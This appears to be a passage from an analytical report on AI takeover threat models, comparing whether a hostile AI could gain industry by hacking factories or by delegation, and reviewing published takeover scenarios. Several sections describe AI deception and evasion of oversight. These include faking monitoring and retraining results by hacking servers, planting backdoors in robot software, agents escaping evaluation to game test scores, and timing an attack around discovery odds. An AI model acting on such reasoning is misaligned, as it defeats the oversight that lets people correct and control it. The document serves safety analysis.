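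Even if agents came to run many firms, those firms might not form a complete industrial base. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one way they could form one in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In his scenario, competing software companies sell a management assistant that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their job. Companies that automate further can negotiate and close deals faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Eventually the mostly automated firms form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The web includes firms in materials, construction, property and utilities, and manufacturers that use robots to build almost anything.

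People in the story eventually realise that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are too widespread, well defended and closely tied to people's basic needs to shut down. As in Kulveit and colleagues' account, this can happen without any AI planning it, as long as each firm prefers trading partners that respond quickly.

A production web would therefore include all the industries it needed to grow, whereas a smaller base could stall because some were missing. But the pressure to join the web would be weak at first, because a firm gains little from deciding in a second if its supplier takes two days to reply. If firms traded at random and 10% of them were automated, only 1% of deals would be between two automated firms. That share would rise to 25% if half of firms were automated, and to 64% if 80% were. Automated firms could make the pressure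 build sooner by seeking each other out, but they would need automated partners in every industry they depended on, including those where robots still can't do the work.

So far there is little sign of AI-run firms trading with each other. Mona once held a video meeting with another AI agent that was trying to learn how to run a business, but the café buys its supplies from ordinary wholesalers and sells coffee to people. In Critch's story, the firms do the damage simply by trading, so the story doesn't depend on whether the AIs of separate firms would ever act together against their owners.

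AI-run firms now produce almost none of the world's industrial output, so an AI that started a conflict today would gain more industry by hacking, even though the rough estimate for hacking is only 0.1% to 1%. Delegation could quickly overtake hacking if existing manufacturers converted. If firms with a tenth of world capacity let agents run their purchasing, production and staff, the AI would have nominal control of 10%, and keeping just a tenth of that would match the upper estimate for hacking.

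## How much control would survive human resistance

Whether an AI could keep even a tenth of the factories it ran with human permission depends on what people did once they realised they were in a conflict. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, uses "takeover" for a situation in which anyone who tried to stop the AI systems, even the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. By that definition, an AI that issues orders to half the world's factories hasn't necessarily taken over.

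### Taking a factory back

This section compares two copies of the motor factory. In the first, AI agents have run purchasing, shifts and payments for years and two human buyers are left, while the second was hacked by an AI last night.

The owners would probably start by revoking the AI's logins. This is easier in the delegated factory, where they know which accounts belong to the agents and could cancel them within minutes, unless the agents also run the login system. Agents that had managed a company's computers for years could have created spare accounts, or could lock the owners out first. In the hacked factory, the owners would first have to find out which accounts the intruder was using, and might prefer to shut everything down, as JLR's managers did.

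Something similar happened in 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to get better test scores. They gained full control of the computers that were evaluating them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports Christiano's view that a company might be unable to afford to undo such a takeover by a much more capable AI, or might not survive the attempt. Zvi suspects that many people don't believe this. Christiano's view seems plausible for a single company in peacetime, given how close JLR's suppliers came to collapse within five weeks. In an open conflict, though, governments would probably accept many bankruptcies to regain control.

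Stopping payments would hurt the delegated factory more than the hacked one. The AI in the hacked factory has no budget to lose, although deliveries would end soon after the owner stopped paying for them. The delegated factory buys copper wire every week, and a bank could freeze its accounts in an afternoon. Suppliers that ship first and invoice later might keep sending wire for a few weeks. In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the investor Prakash Narayanan relies heavily on this kind of pressure, arguing that no single AI can take control of the future while somebody has to pay for every data centre. But if the wire makers and the electricity company were also AI-run, as in Critch's production web, they could keep their own record of who owed what, and a freeze by the bank would matter much less.

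If the owners still want motors, they have to run the factory without the AI. People ran the hacked factory until the attack and can probably do so again, on paper if necessary. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored the power within hours. The delegated factory would be harder to run by hand, because two buyers would have to handle 200 orders a day and some of the newer machines might have no manual controls. But people need manual operation only for goods they can't do without, since stopping the line is enough to deny the AI its motors.

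Cutting the power would stop production in both hacked and delegated factories, though a delegated one might run on its backup generator until the fuel ran out. The AI's own computers also need electricity, and large data centres are a more efficient target than factories because there are far fewer of them. A hacked factory would probably stop when the AI directing it lost its servers, whereas a delegated factory might keep operating by running its agents on computers in the building. Cutting only the data link might not stop production, since Enercon's wind turbines kept generating electricity after losing theirs.

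Workers can resist an AI that controls their factory's computers by walking out. If they all left, production would soon stop, because robots still do so little of the work. Managers would send workers home from a hacked factory, but workers in a factory delegated to an AI would have to decide to leave. Some would stay because they needed the wages, didn't believe the news or preferred the AI to their previous boss.

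People would rarely need to attack a hacked factory, because its owner could switch it off. They might have to storm or bomb a delegated factory that had its own power, loyal staff and locked doors. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three much broader measures that governments could try against an AI that has spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools for fighting the rogue system. A pulse would ruin electronics in human-run factories as well as the AI's. An internet shutdown would be most effective against an AI directing hacked factories remotely, but it would also block people's own orders and payments.

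### Why people might hesitate or fail

All these measures work best when hostile AI agents run only a few factories. If agents ran half of industry, people would depend on them for food, medicine and electricity. An owner can leave a motor factory idle for a month, but a city needs clean water every day. The agents might therefore keep control of the plants that people most need to keep running, even if the owners, the banks and most of the staff opposed them. The fraction of industry an AI keeps could then rise with the amount it managed beforehand.

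The AI would depend on people too. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that data centres need people to run the power grid and to supply spare parts and new graphics chips, which last about five to seven years. An AI that starved the cities would lose the workers who kept its servers running. Until it could replace them, each side would control supplies that the other needed, which might lead to a long standoff.

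People would enter such a standoff in a weaker position if they had forgotten how to run the plants themselves. Companies could slow the loss of skill by making staff operate each plant without the agents for one day a quarter. A factory that lost half its output on each of those days would lose two days' production a year, or less than 1%. For a country, the protection is worth that small loss, but an individual firm gets little of the benefit, so governments would probably have to require the drills.

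People may not know at first which systems are hostile. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of *Robot Insurgency*, an exercise in which players acting as the US president's security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack. The players learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and even then nobody knew the agents' motives. The designers chose that delay, so it shows what specialists consider realistic and isn't a measurement. A week would still give an AI a long time to move money, stock and copies of itself.

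Even with a good test for hostile agents, people would have to choose between shutting down loyal plants and leaving hostile ones running. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI-run plants are hostile, and the test flags 90% of the hostile plants and 10% of the loyal ones. It would flag 45 hostile plants and 95 loyal ones. If people shut down all 140, about two-thirds of the lost production would come from loyal plants. If they waited for better evidence, the 45 hostile plants would keep working for the AI.

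An owner who can't get into the factory will call the police, who may eventually call the army. Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* imagines a future in which armies have replaced soldiers with drones, so the drones sent to retake a factory might run on the same model as the factory. People could put self-destruct switches on the robots, but Astral Codex Ten suggests that a very capable AI might break the cryptography protecting them. A mechanical switch would have no cryptography to break, but somebody would have to get close enough to pull it. An AI that attacked today would mostly face human police and soldiers, so the weakness of relying on drones applies to a later conflict, and therefore more to gradual delegation than to hacking.

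Preparation would help, but some kinds help against only one path. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting American infrastructure from attack by a superintelligent AI. Stronger defences would reduce what an AI could seize by hacking, but they would do much less against an agent that already had a login from the owner. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, set out technical measures that would let governments act together to stop dangerous AI development and deployment. Those measures could work against both hacking and delegation, provided governments had built them before they were needed.

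### One side or several

So far this comparison has counted delegated industry as if one AI commanded all of it. But a shipyard in Korea, a chemical plant in Texas and a robot maker in Shenzhen might use agents from three different suppliers. If only the shipyard's agents turned hostile, the other two could still be making things for people.

A shared model is the most likely thing to unite AI-run factories. Copies of a model have the same training, so they probably have the same flaws. If training had left the model willing to turn on its owners in some situation, every factory that used it would have the same problem. The copies might even act together without exchanging messages, since each could predict what the others would do.

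Copies that can communicate have already cooperated. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* reports that hundreds of agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face. The attack is good evidence that agents can organise themselves without their developer noticing. But those agents came from one company and all stood to gain from better test scores, so it is weak evidence about whether rival companies' models would cooperate.

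Agents in different factories might have different goals. An agent whose goals concern the motor factory's results has no obvious stake in a shipyard on another continent. Zvi notes that an AI that had seized control of its own rewards might just collect them and take no interest in controlling anything else. A thousand such agents could each cheat their owners without acting together as a single force.

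The AI agents running different firms could still agree to revolt together. They would already be exchanging messages about prices and deliveries, and could use the same channels to conspire. But an agent proposing a revolt might be talking to one that is loyal to its owners. If it had to approach the agents of 20 firms, with a 5% chance each time that they would tell their owners, it would have about a 36% chance of reaching all 20 in secret. Copies of the same model would face less of this risk because they could better predict one another's behavior.

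People could also bargain with some AIs against others, as Astral Codex Ten suggests. An owner could offer a loyal AI the continued use of its factory and computers, and the AI might reasonably prefer this to whatever a victorious rival would leave it. But it might refuse if it expected the rival to win. Narayanan calls AI a multiplayer game, which fairly describes companies competing for customers, but competitors sometimes form cartels, and AIs could collude in the same way.

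Different owners would at least give people more warning. Shapira, in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, doubts that anyone at the AI companies has a big red button for stopping an AI. The security expert Zack Korman answers that someone at another company could warn OpenAI, and that if OpenAI had lost control, the president could order drone strikes. If all the factories used a model that ran on its supplier's servers, the supplier could come close to having such a button, because it could cut them all off at once. A hostile model would control more factories under this arrangement, but people could stop it from one place. If the factories ran their own copies, the supplier could not cut them off, and the copies would still share the model's flaws.

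Governments would probably split AI-run industry further among different models. China and the United States each have reasons to keep the other's models out of their power grids and weapons plants. This would limit how much industry any one model could control. But each government might also distrust the other's warnings, and might not mind at first if its rival's factories stopped.

Each factory that stays under human control reduces the AI's share of industry. People could also use these factories to build more, which might keep the AI from ever catching up.

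### When an AI could do without people

A walkout can defeat an AI only while its factories need workers. They no longer need any once the AI population is self-sufficient, which *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines as being able to keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

Under this definition, the AI must have the necessary equipment as well as the ability to run it. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers an AI that could build and maintain power stations but has never done so because people kept the job. If all those people died, the AI might not be able to get robots in place before the grid failed. Cotra expects companies to close this gap quickly, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. This is a forecast of delegation, since companies would install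 the robots themselves. An AI that relied on hacking would have to assemble the same equipment while the owners tried to take it back.

An AI that wanted to kill everyone would need to be more self-sufficient than one that only wanted to rule. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer lists four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction: it would need to have extinction as an objective, control key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to survive without human support.

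In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages of automation. A sector reaches adequacy when its machines can produce something without people, however slowly. Farming hasn't reached this stage, because if everyone stopped farming today, tractors and harvesters would sit idle and output would fall to zero. A sector reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow it down more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders a computer.

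In a conflict, the important quantity is how far output falls when people leave. A complete walkout eventually stops production if it happens before adequacy, but has no effect after supremacy. A sector can be past parity and still lose most of its output in a walkout, as it would if removing the people cut output by 80% and removing the AIs cut it by 90%.

In 2026, Cotra forecast that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. As companies installed AI in more places and built more robots, the production of AI, including mines, chip plants and power stations, would go through the same stages. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never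 happens.

AI research has sped up since Cotra wrote about self-sufficiency in January. According to Zvi, Christiano sees data consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled in the past 6 to 12 months. That is a reason to move the dates for AI research earlier, but it does little to settle the disagreement with Lee, which is mainly about robots.

### Cotra and Lee on hands, repairs and numbers

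Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, and that better AI could therefore make existing machines useful. Lee doubts this because of the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply just the right force. A robot can dance more easily than it can pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that nobody really has the sensors to record what human hands feel, so robots lack data to learn from.

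Brooks's objection may be getting weaker. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a textile glove called Tactus that measures the force at each fingertip and tracks the hand even when an object hides it. Lee also accepts that robots with poor hands could do most jobs if they were cheap and reliable. People might only need to fit bigger knobs to the machines the robots operate.

Lee's argument about repairs is stronger. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor has worn out. A robot population can maintain itself only if each robot does more work in its life than other robots do to build and repair it. More intelligence could help design a better motor, but testing whether the motor lasts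 five years could take a long time.

Lee supports this with the example of Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements. They worked well when Lee visited six years earlier, but they still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of running costs. The example is fair, but thin profits on lunch deliveries are a poor guide to chip production, where Cotra and Collier expect companies to spend heavily to expand.

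Lee suspects that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix what goes wrong. The unwritten knowledge this work requires would be the hardest for an AI to learn. AI Impacts adds that a careful AI would have to test whether it could make chips and run a grid before staking its survival on doing so, and that people would notice such tests much more easily than deceptive intentions. But if they had hired the AI to run the chip plant, its daily work would serve as the test and give them no reason for alarm. A reader of the AI Impacts essay also complained that it overlooked obvious partial solutions. One might be to rely on existing chips while they last. An AI that kept the power on would have several years to learn how to make replacements, though it couldn't expand much in the meantime.

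Lee and Cotra disagree less about scale than their forecasts suggest. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots. Cotra would extrapolate from the growth in production, as people do for solar panels. If makers start at 17,000 humanoids a year, roughly the output in 2025, and double output annually, they will have built 5 million after about eight years, 100 million after 12 and a half and a billion after almost 16. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* derives doubling times of 10 to 16 months for mature types of robot, so annual doubling isn't an extreme assumption. It also finds that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears used in robots' joints, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. Makers would reach that limit in about five years unless the supply of gears grew too.

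Cotra and Lee mainly disagree about whether the timetable has already started. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots may be good enough to start from, while Lee thinks nobody has built the prototype yet. Cotra's timetable also requires fewer robots. A few million might keep a fairly large AI population running, and manufacturers could build that many within ten years if the robots lasted.

### People with earpieces

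An AI could direct human workers until it had better robots. Cotra asked Lee about a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's exact instructions. Lee thinks that, if people were willing to live like that, this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. The workers wouldn't need to understand chip production because the AI would supply the knowledge. Clark imagines a rogue AI paying people to wear sensor gloves for the same purpose.

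Current attempts at AI management are not impressive. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) counts a shop and a café with AI managers among the best available tests of how AI handles messy work, and Luna, one of these managers, couldn't get an employee to arrive on time. More capable agents will presumably give better instructions, but employees could still refuse to follow them.

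The number of workers an AI needs affects how it could get them. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee thinks an AI-run society would still need that many even with much better robots, while Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough. If one adult in a thousand were willing to work for an AI at war with everyone else, it would have almost 6 million recruits. That is too few to meet Lee's estimate, and many of them would live far from the mines and power lines where they were needed. If thousands were enough, the AI would have far more recruits than it needed, and Cotra worries that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could then matter a great deal.

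Delegation would give the AI a large advantage over hacking if humans resisted. The AI would already have workers in the right places who were used to following its instructions, and would only have to persuade enough of them to stay. An AI that had hacked its way in would have to recruit strangers and get them past the owners' security.

### An illustrative estimate

To compare the two paths fairly, we have to ask the same three questions about both: how much of world capacity the AI could reach, how much of that it would control, and how much it would still control after people resisted. The figures in the table are illustrative. Only the 5%, the robots' rough share of factory work, has a basis in data.

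| Case | Within reach | Under the AI's command | Kept after resistance | Starting base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Delegation, weak resistance | 50% | 40% | 30% | 6% |
| Delegation, strong resistance | 50% | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |

For delegation, the "within reach" column shows the capacity that AI agents manage, and the next column shows the part that one commander controls. With weak resistance, delegation gives the AI sixty times as much industry as hacking, a lead of about six doublings. With strong resistance, it gives no advantage. AI agents manage half the world's industry in both cases, so counting AI-run factories would not reveal the difference.

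Splitting the command in half reduces the base from 6% to 3%. The rest of the reduction comes from lowering the share kept from 30% to 1%, so the result depends mainly on the fourth premise, that enough of the delegated base stays under the AI's control when people object. If the commander still had 40%, people would have to stop or recover 99.5% of its factories before delegation left it with no more than hacking would.

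Suppose a factory needs power, workers, materials and working logins, and stops if it loses any one of them. If the AI had a 74% chance of keeping each of these, and the chances were independent, it would keep about 30% of its factories. If it had a 32% chance of keeping each, it would keep about 1%. In reality the chances would be linked, because one general strike or failed power grid could stop thousands of factories at once.

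The table also slightly understates what hacking could achieve, because its hacking figures assume today's robots while its delegation figures assume a future in which agents manage half of industry. Factories would probably have many more robots by then. If an AI could reach 30% of capacity by hacking, with the other two hacking figures unchanged, it would keep 0.6% of capacity, and delegation's advantage under weak resistance would fall from sixty times to ten times. That advantage would grow again over a longer period. The 10% kept after hacking applies to the first work shift, and most of those factories would run out of materials within days, while delegated ones could have months of stock.

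If AI agents managed half of industry with today's robots, they would probably keep closer to 1% than to 30%, because a general walkout would stop almost every factory. To keep 30%, they would need factories that ran with far fewer people, or people who depended on the factories too heavily to dare stop them.

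## What published takeover scenarios assume about industry

Anyone who writes a detailed takeover scenario has to decide how much industry the AI starts with, but few authors give a number. Their assumptions are easiest to compare on four points: how the AI gets its first industrial assets, how large these are when open conflict begins, who built them, and what decides the outcome. The scenarios are evidence only of what their authors find plausible, and several authors warn that the details are probably wrong.

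### Moving early or waiting

In the second half of his 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman contrasted an AI that moves early with one that waits. He expects an early AI to use knowledge-heavy methods, such as stealing money online, hiring people under false pretences and designing weapons that take little machinery to make. If the AI waits, people could build an automated industry and military far larger than anything they control directly. To take over, the AI might then only need the military to stop obeying orders.

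Theft alone wouldn't buy an early AI much industry. Shulman doesn't think tens of billions of dollars would pay for a nation-scale military. If an AI stole $40 billion and spent it all on factories, it would own 0.01% of the world's physical capital, using the $400 trillion total from Davidson's example. The AI's weapons would mainly make people hesitate before destroying its servers, and Shulman accepts that weapons alone wouldn't be enough to take over everything.

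The AI could get more industry through a deal with a government. It might offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind in AI, in return for workers, robots and server farms. With a partner that had 2% of world industry, it would start 4.3 doublings ahead of an AI that had taken over 0.1% by hacking. Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to agree. Shulman answered that each government would fear that another might accept. He also pointed to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which local allies made up most of the conquering forces. His argument is fairly persuasive for a weak state that expects to lose anyway, but less so for one with strong AI of its own.

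An AI might also have to move early even if waiting would give it far more industry. Its developer may replace it with a newer model that has different goals, or somebody may discover its plans.

### Hacking only the servers

In Shulman's central case, the AI hacks only the servers it already runs on. People use software on those servers to retrain the AI, monitor it and examine its reasoning, so an AI that controlled the servers could fake the results. The developers would see a well-behaved system and keep giving it work. People would build the chip plants and robots, and the AI would help design the robots' software, adding hidden flaws that let it take control later. Patel compared this to the work of Ken Thompson, a developer of the Unix operating system, who showed how its maker could give himself a secret login to other people's machines.

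The AI in Shulman's case gets its computers by hacking and its factories by delegation, so its starting base is as large as people choose to make it. The hack is the type AI does best today, because it involves ordinary computers and no machinery. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 gained control of the computers that were evaluating them, which is close to the step Shulman describes. But people discovered that attack, and in Shulman's case the deception has to last while the world builds a robot industry.

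Shulman thinks that would be very hard. Developers can check a thousand random samples of an AI's work and retrain it on what they find, so the AI has to perform well whenever its work might be checked, even when the task is to plan how to suppress a robot rebellion. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

Patel also asked whether the AI's reliance on global supply chains would make it easy to disrupt. Shulman thinks that reliance would constrain an AI that revealed itself early, but would matter much less if the AI stayed hidden, because ordinary supply chains would then be building everything it needed.

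### Factories that people build for the AI

In the first half of the interview with Patel, Shulman estimates how fast people could build such an industry under AI direction. There are too few robots today to do much, but the car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year. At 1.5 tonnes each, they weigh as much as a billion 90 kg robots. People who had lost office jobs to AI could do the manual work, following instructions through headsets. He thinks the robots could be doing more physical work than people within a year, and their number could then double every few months.

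Judging by weight overstates how many robots car factories could build, because robots need many parts that those factories don't make. Building a billion robots a year would take 2,000 times the current supply of the precision gears that limit humanoid production. A very capable AI might design robots that don't need these gears, but somebody would still have to retool the factories.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters published in 2025, gives this idea a timeline. In the ending where the race between companies continues, the leading American AI is secretly working against its developer by the autumn of 2027 while handling the developer's cybersecurity. In 2028 the US and China, each afraid of the other, set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive regulations, and investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost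 their jobs go to work in the zones for very high pay, and the AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The factories are making a million robots a month by the end of that year, but the AI does not attack until mid-2030.

A million robots a month is 20 times the rate at which factories installed industrial robots in 2025. *AI 2027* gives the zones a doubling time of about a year if they had to supply themselves, and less while they can trade with everyone else. Economic growth in the story speeds up about thirtyfold, which would cut a 20-year doubling time to eight months. If robot output doubled every eight months from the end of 2028, the zones would make another 43 million robots before the attack. Working around the clock, these robots could do the work of about 130 million people, slightly more than all of China's manufacturing workers. The industrial base in the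 story is probably even larger, since factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by then.

It would also be missing few industries. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in September 2025 that the AI's owners would want mining robots, construction robots, machine tools and ore-processing equipment as well as humanoids. He expects them to start by buying car factories or partnering with the factories' owners, and to pay millions of people to work in the zones.

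All of this depends on people agreeing to it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, predicts that they would. Investors would want a share of the profits, and in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than every American car maker except Tesla combined. Governments would fear falling behind. If one country's economy grew by 25% a year and its rival's by 50%, the rival's economy would grow 73% relative to the first country's in three years.

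The Astral Codex Ten author's historical model is Willow Run, the factory where Ford was making a bomber an hour three years after the US government asked for it. *AI 2027* has superintelligent planners convert industry in one year, and the Astral Codex Ten author is sceptical of this. The scepticism seems reasonable, but the AI could end up with an equally large industrial base after a slower conversion, provided nobody discovered its plans in the meantime.

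Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. That lends some support to the scenario's forecasts about software, but those about factories remain untested because no such zone exists.

In *AI 2027*, the AI keeps its industry when the conflict begins because it has waited until people can no longer take it back. It could attempt a coup in late 2027, but it holds back because people could probably still unplug it. During 2028, people are building many of the factories, so a walkout would badly slow the special economic zones. By 2030, robots do the work and the AI runs the weapons.

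Yet in the story, humanity's last plausible chance to keep control comes in December 2027, before the zones exist and while the AI has almost no industry. People lose that chance because nobody with enough authority tries to stop the AI afterwards.

### Scenarios that start with almost no industry

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 Cold Takes essay that AI could defeat humanity even if it were no more capable than skilled people. If training such an AI takes 10^30 calculations and running one copy takes 10^14 a second, the computers that trained it could run about 300 million copies for a year. That would equal 6% of the world's working-age population, although the copies would have no bodies with which to do physical work.

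The AIs would also need protection from being switched off. Karnofsky imagines an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. People whom the AIs had persuaded, deceived or threatened could rent or buy it in their own names, so the authorities might not realise what it was. The headquarters could start very small and grow by buying equipment. Once the AIs had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

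When the headquarters attacked, AIs elsewhere could keep people from making much use of their own servers and robots. If the headquarters had 1% of world industry and people could use only a tenth of the rest, its industry would have to double 3.3 times to match what they could use, instead of 6.6 times. One reader objected that people would also start fighting once they saw the warning signs, and would have more reason to unite than the factions in a civil war. That would help people most while the headquarters was still small.

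Karnofsky thinks the danger might be even greater if people had deployed very few AIs. A single escaped AI would then find plenty of computing power and little competition for it. But it would also find fewer factories equipped with robots. An AI can start running on a rented server within minutes, while a factory without robots would still need them installed after an AI took it over.

Clymer, in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), describes an AI that decides it can't wait for delegation because rival AIs are improving and company bosses and heads of state take too long to hand anything over. The AI has secretly taken control of its developer's data centres and assembled hidden clusters equivalent to 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, paid for with money from remote jobs, trading and scams. It provokes a war between the US and China, then uses weapons that kill most of humanity,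 which Clymer describes as reducing people to the AI's own level of physical power.

In Clymer's story, the AI has already equipped hidden bases on every major continent with batteries, excavators, manufacturing machines and weapons. It recruits survivors to work there and uses decoys to draw the remaining missiles. By January 2027 only 3% of people are alive, and by 2031 robots outnumber human workers. Clymer calls the story a nightmare, not a prediction.

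In Clymer's story, people outnumber robots by a million to one in August 2026, which would mean about 8,000 robots worldwide. The real number was already higher, since about 54,000 humanoids had shipped since the start of 2025, or one for every 150,000 people.

The AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) also starts with very little industry. According to SuperSummary's account, the AI, Sable, steals a copy of itself, gains access to 2,000 graphics chips and has a human helper put some advanced robots in a remote barn. It then causes a pandemic to weaken people's control without destroying the infrastructure it still depends on, so it needs a disease that lets it choose whom to save.

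The pandemic makes people delegate more to AI. They devote every available graphics chip to running a version of Sable that designs treatments, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. Factories start making androids to replace the dead. The AI gets most of its industry with people's consent, after it has attacked them.

Sable later makes itself much more intelligent and invents molecular factories that could double in as little as an hour. At that rate, an AI with 0.1% of industry would match the rest in ten hours. Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending, human defeat, as a prediction. On the book's website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* argues that closing one route wouldn't help for long. If governments secured the world's biology laboratories, for example, a superintelligence might buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory.

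### Whether a winner needs factories

Some writers on AI takeover think an AI could win with hardly any industry. Karnofsky summarises the standard argument, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a superintelligence might invent weapons that are quick and cheap to build yet strong enough to defeat every army. If an AI needed only 0.1% of human capacity to win, one with 0.1% of world industry would have enough on the first day.

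A disabling first strike could have a similar effect. If it stopped 99% of human industry but left the AI's own factories running, it would save the AI 6.6 doublings of its industry, as many as an AI starting with 1% of industry would need to catch up.

Patel raised the opposite doubt, that even a large industrial advantage may not win a war. The Taliban and the Viet Cong outlasted the United States with old weapons and poor economies. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position, but legal and ethical limits kept them from suppressing the resistance. An AI might ignore those limits and watch everyone through their phones. The examples also suggest that an AI with few factories would struggle to win as these guerrillas did. They could hide in villages and live off farmland, but an AI would depend on data centres and chip plants, which are fixed positions that an army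 could destroy.

A stronger objection to the idea that an AI doesn't need industry is that destroying the human economy would also cut off the AI's own supplies. Power grids could fail within days without operators, and nobody would be making spare parts. A commenter on Clymer's story argued that the surviving 3% of people couldn't maintain the necessary industry, so the AI would soon stop working. Most factories it had seized by hacking would also stop.

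Supporters of the first-strike view have a decent reply. Three percent of humanity is 240 million people, several times the tens of millions that Lee thinks an AI-run society would need, although many would have the wrong skills or live in the wrong places. The AI could also prepare its own power supply. If each chip draws 700 watts and a solar panel averages 70 watts over day and night, 10,000 chips need about 100,000 panels, plus batteries, and a company could buy that many panels without attracting much attention.

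After a successful strike, the AI might also have decades to rebuild, because nobody would be left to compete with it. It could salvage chips and solar panels from abandoned buildings. If a sixth of the chips failed each year, 16% would still work after ten years, which could be millions of chips if the AI had started with most of the world's supply. It could then make new chips with simpler machines that today's companies reject as too slow.

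Shulman calls the equipment for such a recovery a "seed". It would have to produce more parts than it lost to decay. He thinks it would have to be very large unless the AI developed new technology. Repair is probably the hardest task, since even FANUC's robots don't seem to fix one another.

An AI might therefore win a war with very little industry and then fail because it couldn't maintain itself. To avoid this, it would need to have a small but nearly complete industrial base that didn't depend on anyone else before it attacked. Astral Codex Ten likewise predicts that hostile AIs would want their own industry first, so that they could kill everyone "without the lights going out". An AI could buy some of the equipment for this base through companies that looked ordinary. Assembling the base by hacking factories on the night of the attack would be much harder.

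### How hacking and delegation combine

When people choose to automate industry, they increase what an AI could later seize by hacking. The earlier estimate of 0.6% for a world with more robots may be too low, because factories with that many robots would probably also run for longer without people. If the AI kept 30% of those factories instead of 10%, it would have 1.8% of world industry, 18 times the estimate for today's robots. Karnofsky adds that AIs could help people manufacture robots with hidden back doors, which would make the later hack easier.

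An AI could also hack the agents that run a factory. Taking over a purchasing agent would give it a budget, working logins and suppliers who were used to the agent's orders. Clymer's AI does something similar when it replaces rival AIs in their data centres with imitations that share its goals. If those rivals ran factories, the AI would gain control of them without touching the machinery. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs agree to merge into a successor, which people approve because they think it will keep the peace. Either replacement or merger could put factories that used different models under one AI's control.

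A small hack at the start can give an AI years to gain control of industry through delegation. Suppose the share of industry it would control doubles every year, and people have a 60% chance each year of discovering its plans and stopping it. Waiting a year cuts its expected share by 20% (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), so it does better by acting immediately. If it hacks the monitoring system and cuts the yearly chance of discovery to 10%, its expected share grows by 80% a year (2 × 0.9 = 1.8), so it does better by waiting. Once growth slows to 10% a year, it no longer gains by waiting, because its expected share falls by 1% a year (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

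This is a simplification, because an AI would care about its chance of winning and not just its average share of industry. Still, it explains why Shulman's hidden AI and the one in *AI 2027* can wait, while Clymer's has to act soon because its rivals are improving fast. Good monitoring might make an AI fight sooner, but with less industry.

In the gradual disempowerment scenario and Critch's production web scenario, AI could come to run a large industrial base without any hack or plan, but neither scenario specifies when an open conflict would begin.

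### The starting bases compared

In the table, the shares of world industry are inferences from the stories, because none of the authors gives one.

| Scenario | First industrial assets | Who built them | Size the authors state | Inferred share when conflict opens | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, early branch | Purchases with stolen money, or a deal with a government | People, mostly for other purposes | Little hardware | About 0.01%, or a few percent with a government's help | Threats, bargaining and human allies |
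| Shulman, late branch and mixed case | Robots and factories that people let AI run | People and robots under AI direction | Far more than people control directly | Over 50% | The automated military stops obeying |
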